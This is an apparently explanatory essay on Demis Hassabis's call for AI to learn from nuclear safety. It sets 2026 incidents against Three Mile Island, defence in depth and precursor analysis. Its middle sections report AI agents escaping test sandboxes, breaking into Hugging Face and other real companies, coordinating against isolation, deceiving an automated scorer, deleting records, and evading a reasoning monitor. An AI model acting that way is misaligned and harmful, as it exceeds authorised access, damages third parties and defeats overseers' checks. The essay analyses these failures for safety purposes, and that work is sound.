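# Demis Hassabis's call in Dublin for AI to learn safety from the nuclear industry

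## What Hassabis said in Dublin

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher and co-founder of Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. On 14 October 2026, at a government summit in Dublin, he said that the AI industry should borrow safety practices from older fields that handle dangerous things, naming the nuclear sector and biology. He was comparing AI with the industry that runs reactors, rather than with the weapons and treaties that people often have in mind when they compare AI with nuclear technology. The reactor industry has about seventy years of operating experience, including several bad accidents, so it is possible to check which of its practices worked, what they cost, and whether they could apply to anything in AI.

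### The summit and the speaker

The Irish government convened the International AI Summit at the Royal Dublin Society in Dublin while Ireland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Burne (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' warns humanity could be 'toast'* that EU leaders debated AI regulation and global governance a month later. Attendance at the summit was by invitation only. Its theme was the use of AI to transform Europe's competitiveness, according to the event's official web page, the Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit* (2026). Most of the programme dealt with business uses, computing capacity and new products. Governance was one of the secondary strands, under the heading "trustworthy AI governance as a competitiveness advantage".

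Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026) puts attendance at about 1,500. The attendees included European commissioners and executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis was giving a safety warning at an event about growth, which may be partly why he paired it with a plea for balance.

In spring 2026, the host of a talk at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) introduced Hassabis as a chess prodigy, video game developer, scientist, entrepreneur and Nobel laureate. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict the structures of proteins. Press reports disagree about his current job. In May, The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) called him co-founder and chief executive, and Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis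 calls for creation of AI standards body*, still called him chief executive on 14 July. By the time of the summit, most outlets called him chair, and some added a second post, chief scientist at Alphabet, Google's parent company, or at Google itself. The Taiwanese site 蕃新聞 still called him chief executive on 15 October, in *Google DeepMind執行長警告 AI 駭客攻擊是「早期警訊」籲速推國際監管* (2026). The most likely explanation is that he changed roles between mid-July and mid-October and that a few newsrooms had not updated his title.

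He has a stake in the matter under either title. The incidents he described as warnings involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with Google DeepMind, so he risked little by raising them. But his proposed remedy, certification for advanced AI, would bind his own company too.

### Agents, loss of control and misuse

The warning was about AI agents, which are AI models that take actions, such as running code or using websites, over many steps with little supervision. An agent that knows network security well can attempt a break-in instead of just explaining how one works, as a chatbot would. The agents that worry safety researchers most run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

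An AI agent can do harm through misuse or loss of control. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a company's network and it does, that is misuse, because a person is using the AI system to do harm. If the agent breaks in on its own, as a shortcut in a task that nobody meant to involve a break-in, that falls under loss of control, which means that an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop. The damage to the company may be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ, because restricting who may use a model does not stop it from acting against its developer's intentions when the developer is the one using it.

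Nuclear engineers and biologists use a similar division. In a nuclear power station, "safety" usually means preventing accidents and "security" means preventing theft and sabotage, and people with different training handle each. Biologists distinguish biosafety from biosecurity in much the same way. The incidents Hassabis had in mind fall under safety. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems without permission, and one sent a false murder tip to a police website. Nuclear safety practice is therefore most directly relevant to his warning, although nuclear security practice would also be relevant if someone stole a frontier model.

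### The remarks

The fullest English account of the speech is The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). It quotes Hassabis describing the hacking incidents as "early warning shots" and adding that "systems aren't that powerful yet, so the incidents aren't that major". The same phrase appears in the standfirst of The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026), so he almost certainly used it. 蕃新聞 credits the quotation to Reuters, and The News International probably drew on Reuters too, in which case the two reports would count as a single source.

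Hassabis then said that incidents could become major, "looking into next year and the next couple years", unless the industry, individual companies and governments did more to secure these systems. He was warning that a disaster becomes possible if safeguards stay as they are, not predicting one by 2028. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), a second article from the same outlet, explains that the same weaknesses have bigger consequences as systems get stronger.

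Hassabis said that new models should probably go first into isolated environments with no connection to the internet, according to a Spanish dispatch from the news agency AFP, the only source for this suggestion. CR Hoy's *Presidente de Google DeepMind* (2026) and La Nación's *Líder de Google DeepMind advierte que agentes de IA podrían provocar incidentes* (2026) both carried the dispatch, which paraphrased the remark and included the "probably". A closed environment of this kind, built so that a model's actions cannot reach outside systems, is usually called a sandbox. AFP added that other companies' models had escaped from the closed environments in which their developers were testing them. The lack of any connection is therefore an important part of the suggestion, because a sandbox that filters its link to the internet depends on the filter.

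The nuclear comparison rests on three reports. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) paraphrases it in the headline. The News International's first article reports Hassabis as saying that much work remains in "cross-pollinating ideas" from fields like biology or the nuclear sector, but the outlet printed this without quotation marks, so the wording may be the reporter's. 刘 (2026), in the Chinese-language report *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”* for the business outlet Yicai, writes that Hassabis urged the AI industry to draw on the mature experience of high-risk fields such as biology and nuclear technology and to build stricter safeguards. He added that there is still "a lot of work to do" on this, the only phrase 刘 puts in quotation marks. The English here is translated back from Chinese, so the exact words are unreliable, but it is close enough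 to The News International's paraphrase that he very likely said something of the sort.

Both of these longer accounts are about ideas and experience, and neither has Hassabis saying that specialists from the two fields should help contain risky AI systems. That would be a natural next step, though, because much of what a reactor operator or a laboratory safety officer knows is not in any manual, and a company that wanted their experience would probably have to hire or consult them. Neither account names a particular practice, and "biology" is even vaguer than "nuclear". The most obvious meaning is the handling of dangerous microbes in laboratories, but it could also include drug trials or controls on synthetic DNA.

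The Irish Times paraphrased his last remark as saying that regulation of AI had to be balanced against seizing its opportunities. The News International's first article quotes him asking for a certification process that is "proportionate with the risks as we see it" and that can change quickly as the technology moves. Aristegui Noticias reports that he also wanted an international body to set the standards, flexible enough not to hold back innovation.

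Hassabis had said most of this before. In June 2025 he called for "smart, adaptable regulation", as Geo News' *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025) reported, and in July 2026 he proposed a standards body for AI. At Stanford in May he had compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change as problems for the whole world. In Dublin he compared it with nuclear power stations instead, which shifts attention from how rival states can restrain one another to the more everyday question of how an organisation can run something dangerous for decades without a serious accident.

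### The argument in premises

Set out in order, with the unstated steps filled in, the case runs as follows.

1. In 2026 AI agents got out of tests and into real systems, against their developers' intentions.
2. They did little harm because the models were still fairly weak.
3. Models are getting stronger fast, so the same kind of failure could do serious harm within a year or two unless safeguards improve.
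4. The nuclear industry and biology have practices that keep serious dangers under control, and AI lacks them or has only weak versions.
5. Those practices, or enough of them, would also work on AI.

Therefore AI companies and governments should adopt them now, with a strictness that matches the risk.

Hassabis stated the first three steps more or less outright. The claim that the agents' weakness explains the lack of harm is open to some doubt, because luck and other people's precautions also played a part. The police website's spam filter caught the false murder tip, as 刘 notes. If anything, this makes the warning more pressing, because an agent no stronger than today's could do more damage if no filter stopped it.

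The timing is harder to judge. It depends on how fast models become more capable and safeguards improve, and reports of the speech contain no figures for either. According to The Stanford Daily, Hassabis had said at Stanford that AI was moving about ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, a comparison that conveys urgency but can't be tested.

The older fields have a good but not spotless safety record. Reactors have melted down, and pathogens have escaped from laboratories. A defender of the comparison can reply that both fields learned from these failures and changed their practice, and that AI should do the same.

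Hassabis's call depends mostly on the claim that nuclear safety practices would work on AI, and the reported remarks include no argument for it. One reason for doubt is that engineers design a reactor from parts whose behaviour they can measure and whose failures they understand well, while developers train a frontier model on data and find out afterwards what it can do. Another is that an AI agent may find and exploit gaps in its containment to finish a task, which a reactor does not do. But much of nuclear practice addresses problems that AI companies share, such as tired operators and managers who don't want to hear bad news, and has little to do with the physics of reactors.

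### Three meanings of "nuclear lessons"

How strong the comparison is depends on what one wants to borrow, and the phrase "nuclear lessons" covers at least three things.

Learning safety from the nuclear industry can mean adopting its engineering methods, such as placing several barriers in a row, calculating how often a system will fail, and physically separating a hazard from the public. Hassabis's suggestion of offline testing is a method of this kind. A company can adopt such methods immediately, without anyone's permission. Whether they work is a technical question, and the answer may differ from one method to the next. Disconnecting a computer is simple, but calculating how often an AI agent will misbehave requires failure rates that may not exist.

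It can also mean the habits of organisations. Nuclear operators report small faults, study them, and let outsiders review their work. These habits are in principle the easiest part for AI companies to adopt, because they don't require a theory of how neural networks function. The obstacle is commercial competition, which will make it hard for a company to slow down over a fault that hurt nobody. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told reporters on her way into the summit that competition was so intense that no AI company seemed to spend enough time and resources on testing, according to the AFP dispatch in CR Hoy.

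Or it can mean regulation by a public authority that licenses a plant before it runs, inspects it afterwards and can order it to shut down. The certification process Hassabis described resembles this, but he also wants rules that can change quickly, and his reported remarks did not address how that differs from nuclear licensing. Nuclear licensing is slow, and it is thorough partly because designs stay fixed for years while reviewers work through them. Frontier models change faster than that. Someone could consistently want AI to adopt the nuclear industry's engineering and habits but not its licensing system, and Hassabis's call for balance suggests that he may be close to that position.

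## Small incidents as warnings: Three Mile Island and the AI incidents of 2026

Most of the incidents that Hassabis called warning shots happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could hack. To measure a model's full ability, testers switch off the filters that normally stop it from carrying out attacks and rely on a sandbox to contain it. In July 2026, both companies learned that their agents had been attacking real systems anyway.

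Nuclear engineers call a minor event a precursor if it shares its causes with a possible serious accident. Hassabis was in effect calling the 2026 incidents precursors. The best-known nuclear precursor happened at a reactor in Ohio eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident. It began the same way but did the reactor no serious harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In a technical report a month later, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to the research model, which it had trained to be highly persistent. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production data servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control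 of part of its cloud systems. They also used several accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion, replace credentials and reconstruct what the agents had done.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research then examined the agents' logs. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had first said that the agents were after the test's answers.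 The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no fee, apart from about $400,000 of free use of its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where noted.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the unknown attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and on 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Within days OpenAI had blocked the test, cut the test environment's outside connections, shut down the research model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

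By then OpenAI had had several warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving one another messages, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to a hacking test where agents were again exchanging messages. They advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI spent the next two days closing the weaknesses it had found. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

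OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response, and that the leaders of its incident response did not understand at the time what the messages between agents meant. The outside investigators did not examine how OpenAI handled the warnings, so this part of the account comes only from the company, though it is more credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI.

### Anthropic's four incidents

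OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. OpenAI's agents had got out through previously unknown software flaws, whereas Anthropic's models used an internet connection that the company and its testing partner had left open by mistake.

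The models had instructions to break into a fictional target, and Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, including one at a security company, and then used that company's credentials to go further. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

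No alarm revealed any of these incidents. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing, and the January incident went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic's first search missed it because the search covered only runs in which the company thought internet access was possible. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no further cases as serious.

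Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Afterwards, it paused its hacking tests and some of its training, and built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, which is close to the offline testing that Hassabis suggested. The same post mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

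More cases emerged in September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved in ways an outside evaluator would call problematic. The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm. However, OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in was still the most severe incident the company had seen.

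### A stuck valve at Davis-Besse

A pressurised-water reactor keeps its cooling water under high pressure so that it stays liquid. If the pressure climbs too far, a relief valve opens to lower it and should then close. If the valve sticks open, the reactor loses cooling water through it. The core keeps producing heat even after the chain reaction stops, so without water it eventually melts.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio built by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators saw a high water level on their gauge and wrongly cut back the emergency pumps. The gauge measured the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system, and the stuck valve was on top of that tank. Water escaping through the valve draws more water into the tank, so the gauge can read high while the core is running short. After about 20 minutes the operators closed a second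 valve behind the first. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the incident had no serious consequences.

Babcock & Wilcox and the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both investigated. One of the manufacturer's engineers wrote in an internal memo that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have lost its water cover and that the fuel might have been damaged. In February 1978, thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the company urged it to give operators more precise instructions. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the official inquiry that reported in October 1979, said the warning "fell between the cracks" and concluded that the company could have prevented the accident by acting on it.

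An NRC official also pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar analysis that April, and the manufacturer took nine months to reply. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors, but neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC had told the company's customers.

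### Three Mile Island

John Kemeny, the mathematician who chaired the commission on the Three Mile Island accident, wrote that it began with "an extremely small and unimportant malfunction" at the Pennsylvania plant at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 (Kemeny, 1979, *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*). The first fault was probably in equipment that purifies water for the steam system. Pressure in the reactor rose, and the relief valve opened as it should but then failed to close.

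A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators saw a high water level, as operators at Davis-Besse had, and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Water escaped through the valve for over two hours. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps running.

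About half the core melted, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The containment building and other barriers held back nearly all the dangerous radioactive material, and the small releases had no detectable health effects. The reactor never ran again. The commission had estimated the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the plant, and more if it could not.

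Three Mile Island had an earlier warning when its relief valve stuck open a year before the accident. The plant's managers responded by installing the misleading light. Analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other reactors, and their summaries could take months to reach the right person. The training department held one two-hour class a year on what had gone wrong at other plants.

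### What the nuclear industry built afterwards

Companies that ran American reactors already had to report unusual events before 1979. The commission found that the reports from Three Mile Island were often incomplete, with poor analysis of failures. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to study operating experience across all plants, and the companies founded their own institute to share it.

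The NRC also tightened its rules on what operators must report and how quickly. An operator that declares an emergency now has to notify the NRC within an hour. Less urgent events have deadlines of four or eight hours, and a full written report is due within 60 days. Operators must report any condition that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job, even if the system wasn't needed at the time. An event like the one at Davis-Besse must therefore be reported even if it doesn't damage the reactor.

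The NRC uses the reports in precursor analysis, which it began in 1979. Analysts take an event as given and estimate the chance that it would have led to core damage. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a relief valve sticks open, operators fail to close the backup valve in 1 case out of 20, and in 1 out of 50 of those cases they also fail to keep the emergency pumps running. The chance of core damage, given the stuck valve, is then 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 1,000. The NRC treats an event as a precursor if this chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

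The result of the multiplication is only as accurate as the numbers used. At Three Mile Island, the same misunderstanding of the reactor's condition led the operators to leave the backup valve open and turn down the pumps. Once they had made the first error, the second was very likely, so the true chance in the example could be close to 1 in 20. Analysts need to understand how an accident unfolds before they can estimate how close an event came to one.

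The method also picks out the few events that matter. In the first large study, published in 1982, a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale was introduced in 1990, after the much worse accident at Chernobyl. It runs from 1 to 7, with each step about ten times as severe as the last. Three Mile Island is rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7. Events with no safety significance are rated 0, below the scale. An event that releases no radiation can still be rated as high as 3 if most of the layers of protection against an accident failed.

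### What AI companies must report

Two sets of rules for reporting AI incidents now cover the main developers of frontier models. In the European Union, the AI Act requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets the deadlines. The European Commission gained new enforcement powers under the Act in August 2026 and has asked all the major AI companies what safety measures they have in place, according to the AFP dispatch in CR Hoy. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to report what it calls critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office.

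| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor rules | A declared emergency | 1 hour |
| | Lesser events, including a condition that could have disabled a safety system | 4 or 8 hours for the more urgent; written report within 60 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
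| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | The same, with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The deadlines are reasonable, but the triggers are too narrow to cover precursors. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A third trigger is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in meets none of these tests.

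It might meet the remaining one, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained commands disguised as other commands. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, so a lawyer could argue either way. The EU code is broader. Its category of cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, so it probably covers the break-in, at least as far as GPT-5.6 Sol was involved.

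Newer American proposals have a similar gap. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face incident as a reason for it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the act would require companies to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only when they happen outside structured testing. Nearly everything OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer happened during structured testing. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

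AI has no equivalent of the nuclear event scale either. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that labels events as incidents or hazards. An AI wrote the summary in its entry on the Claude cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 incidents by then.

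### From small incidents to large ones

Hassabis's argument resembles the memo about Davis-Besse. The engineer who wrote it thought the incident would probably have been worse in a reactor at full power, and Hassabis thinks the AI incidents would probably have been worse with stronger models. But the engineer could name every step from the stuck valve to a damaged core. Precursor analysis depends on knowing such a sequence, and it is unclear whether there is one for AI.

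A small incident can warn of a larger one when an agent in a test attacks a real system by mistake, because the damage depends largely on which system it happens to reach. Claude Opus 4.7 mistakenly deleted records at a company because of its name. If a hospital had had that name, the same mistake could have put patients at risk, even without a stronger model. That luck is the closest AI equivalent of the low power level at Davis-Besse, which also kept the harm small though nobody had planned it as a safeguard.

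The path to a lasting loss of control is much less certain. Some safety researchers worry that agents could gain hidden access to their developer's computers, weaken the monitoring and keep that access until more capable models join them. Parts of this have happened. OpenAI reported that agents gained administrator-level control of some of its cloud systems on 19 July, and that agents in a separate test regained access using material that earlier agents had left behind. But the agents were trying to score well on a test, and they made little effort to hide from people. In its own four cases, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. Nobody has failure rates for the remaining steps, so a figure like the NRC's 1 in 1,000 would be guesswork.

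Many security specialists think the incidents had more ordinary causes. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) quotes experts who blamed preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built, and who noted that the companies had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards. Northeastern University's *AI has been stepping out of bounds. Should you be worried?* (2026) cites experts who pointed to poor oversight and misunderstood instructions. Mills reported that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face break-in as a one-off because the test was unusual and controls have improved since.

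The AI incidents did involve ordinary lapses. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been sealed. But ordinary lapses also led to Three Mile Island, including a badly designed indicator light and an unanswered memo, and that accident destroyed a reactor. Incidents with ordinary causes can still be good warnings, because those causes are probably the most likely to recur.

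The lapses don't fully explain what the models did. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. It had withdrawn that interpretation by September, after its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Even the research model that stopped on its own may have done so by luck, because it kept attacking in most replays. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who also doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents.

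Other results from Anthropic count against a simple version of Hassabis's warning, that stronger models automatically cause worse incidents. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. That is a substantial improvement, but 30 per cent is still high, and the models may behave differently in the real world. The filters on Anthropic's released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth. However, one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated.

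It is also easier to recognise a precursor after the accident. Babcock & Wilcox had one alarming memo among a lot of other paperwork, and AI companies have tens of thousands of odd episodes to sort through. They can't yet rank these, as the Oak Ridge team did, by the chance that each would have ended in disaster. They could start with a cruder measure, the number of protective layers left when each episode ended. By that measure the alert on 27 June was serious, because agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were already working together inside its research systems.

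On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew about, but by 8 July its agents had found a new way to exchange messages and were back on the internet. This is a reason to record more about an incident than the particular weakness involved.

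## How reactor designers layer protection and calculate risk

Reactor engineers assume that some faults will survive every inspection and repair, so they build several layers of protection, arranged so that no single failure leads to disaster. They call this defence in depth. They also estimate how often all the layers will fail at once. AI companies can copy the layers fairly easily, but they will find it much harder to produce the estimate, and without it nobody can tell how much protection the layers give.

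### The five levels

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes reactor safety guidance, sorts the layers into five levels, each of which takes over if the one before it fails. The aims below come from the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), and the examples are typical of a water-cooled reactor.

| Level | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
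| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | A steel pressure vessel much stronger than normal running requires |
| 2 | Detect abnormal operation and bring it under control | A control system that cuts power when temperature or pressure drifts |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Emergency pumps that start automatically when a cooling pipe breaks |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit what escapes | Portable pumps and generators, and staff who have practised using them |
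| 5 | Limit the harm from a radioactive release | Evacuation of the area and iodine tablets for residents |

The levels protect four physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the ceramic fuel, the metal tubes that hold it, the steel cooling circuit and the containment building. At Three Mile Island, only the containment building fully worked. Early reactors had roughly levels 1 to 3. Engineers added levels 4 and 5 as they learned how a core melts, partly from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

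Prevention comes first because a plant is easier to predict while it is running normally than after something has broken. The IAEA's advisers wrote that having several layers of protection does not justify running a plant with one missing. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to doing that in their 2026 hacking tests, which relied on the sandbox alone. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test for which the operators had disabled safety systems.

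Five levels protect much less if one event can defeat several of them, so the IAEA's advisers treated independence between levels as essential. They singled out fire, flood and earthquake as hazards that could start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to deal with it. Designers therefore put duplicate safety systems in separate rooms, behind fire barriers. Independence is sometimes impossible, as with the pressure vessel. If it burst suddenly, no later level could be relied on to keep the core cool, so engineers take extra care in choosing the steel, setting strength margins and inspecting the vessel regularly.

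### From a broken pipe to an accident rate

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often accidents will happen by combining the failure rates of a system's parts and operators. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide by staff of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

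Analysts begin by listing as many initiating events as they can think of. An initiating event is anything that disturbs normal operation and requires the safety systems to respond, such as a broken pipe or the loss of electricity from outside the plant. Analysts then estimate how often each event will happen, using operating records where these exist.

For each initiating event, designers draw an event tree, a diagram that branches at every safety system that should respond, depending on whether the system works or fails. Each path through the tree is a possible accident sequence that ends with the core either safe or damaged.

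Analysts get the probability of each branch from a fault tree, which starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to its causes. Suppose an emergency cooling system fails if its pump does not start (5 times in 1,000), if its valve sticks (3 in 1,000) or if someone has left it switched off after maintenance (2 in 1,000). Any one of these faults disables the system, so analysts join them with an "OR" gate and add their probabilities, which gives about 1 in 100. If the system fails only when several things go wrong together, analysts join them with an "AND" gate and multiply the probabilities, provided that the faults are independent.

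The last step is to multiply along each route that ends in core damage and add up the results, as the NRC describes it:

core damage frequency = the sum, over all initiating events, of (frequency of the event × probability that the safety systems then fail)

The American benchmark is about one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). The United States has a little under 100 power reactors, so if each only just met the benchmark, the country could expect about one core-damage event a century. The benchmark stands in for safety goals that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986. Under those goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' existing risk of sudden accidental death, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to their risk of dying of cancer.

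When the NRC decides whether to license or close a plant, it considers this number along with safety margins, compliance with its ordinary rules and whether defence in depth is intact. Siu and colleagues call this approach "risk-informed".

### Why a shared cause matters so much

Suppose an initiating event happens once in 100 years, and a plant has two emergency cooling systems, either of which can save the core. Each fails once in 100 demands, like the one above. If the failures are independent, the accident rate is

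1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000 per year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from something that disables both. Perhaps the same technician has set both valves wrongly. The sum changes as follows:

- Both fail from the shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Each fails for its own reasons: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- Both fail for their own reasons, by coincidence: 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081
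- Both fail, in total: 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081
- Accident rate: 0.01 × 0.001081 = 0.00001081 per year, or about 1 in 92,500

The accident rate is about eleven times higher, although each system is as reliable as before. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one cause disables several protective layers at once. Such failures account for over 90 per cent of the risk in the example.

Adding a third cooling system would lower the accident rate by only about 7 per cent if the shared cause disables all three, whereas it would make an accident 100 times rarer if failures were independent. Keeping two systems and making them less alike would help far more. If only 1 per cent of failures were shared, the rate would fall to about 2 in a million per year. Designers therefore like to pair an electric pump with one that runs on steam.

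### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site. It disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency generators by soaking the generators themselves, their electrical switchgear or the seawater pumps that cooled them. Over the next few days the cores of all three reactors melted.

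If each generator had failed independently once in every 100 times it was needed, the chance of losing a particular 12 together would have been 1 in a trillion trillion. The real chance was roughly the chance of a big enough wave. The surviving generator used air instead of seawater for cooling, and its switchgear stayed dry. The generator kept two other reactors at the plant safe.

The flood also weakened most of the five levels. Operators worked in the dark and lost many of their gauges, so they could not tell how much water was left in the reactors. Debris and radiation slowed the crews trying to bring in portable equipment. Local authorities had to evacuate well over 100,000 people from a region that an earthquake had just hit.

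Fukushima's designers allowed for a tsunami of about 3 metres, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, later raised that to 5.7 metres. In 2008 TEPCO's own staff calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but the company had not strengthened the plant by the time of the 2011 accident, which therefore involved an ignored warning as well as a common-cause failure.

Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017) argue in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* that the accident confirmed the merits of defence in depth. They work for EDF, which runs France's reactors, so they are hardly neutral, but the surviving generator is evidence for their view. The plant had many layers of protection, but too few that could survive the same flood.

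### How good the numbers have been

In 1975, the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full risk assessment of nuclear power plants. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The team also concluded that non-nuclear accidents and disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people than 100 reactors were.

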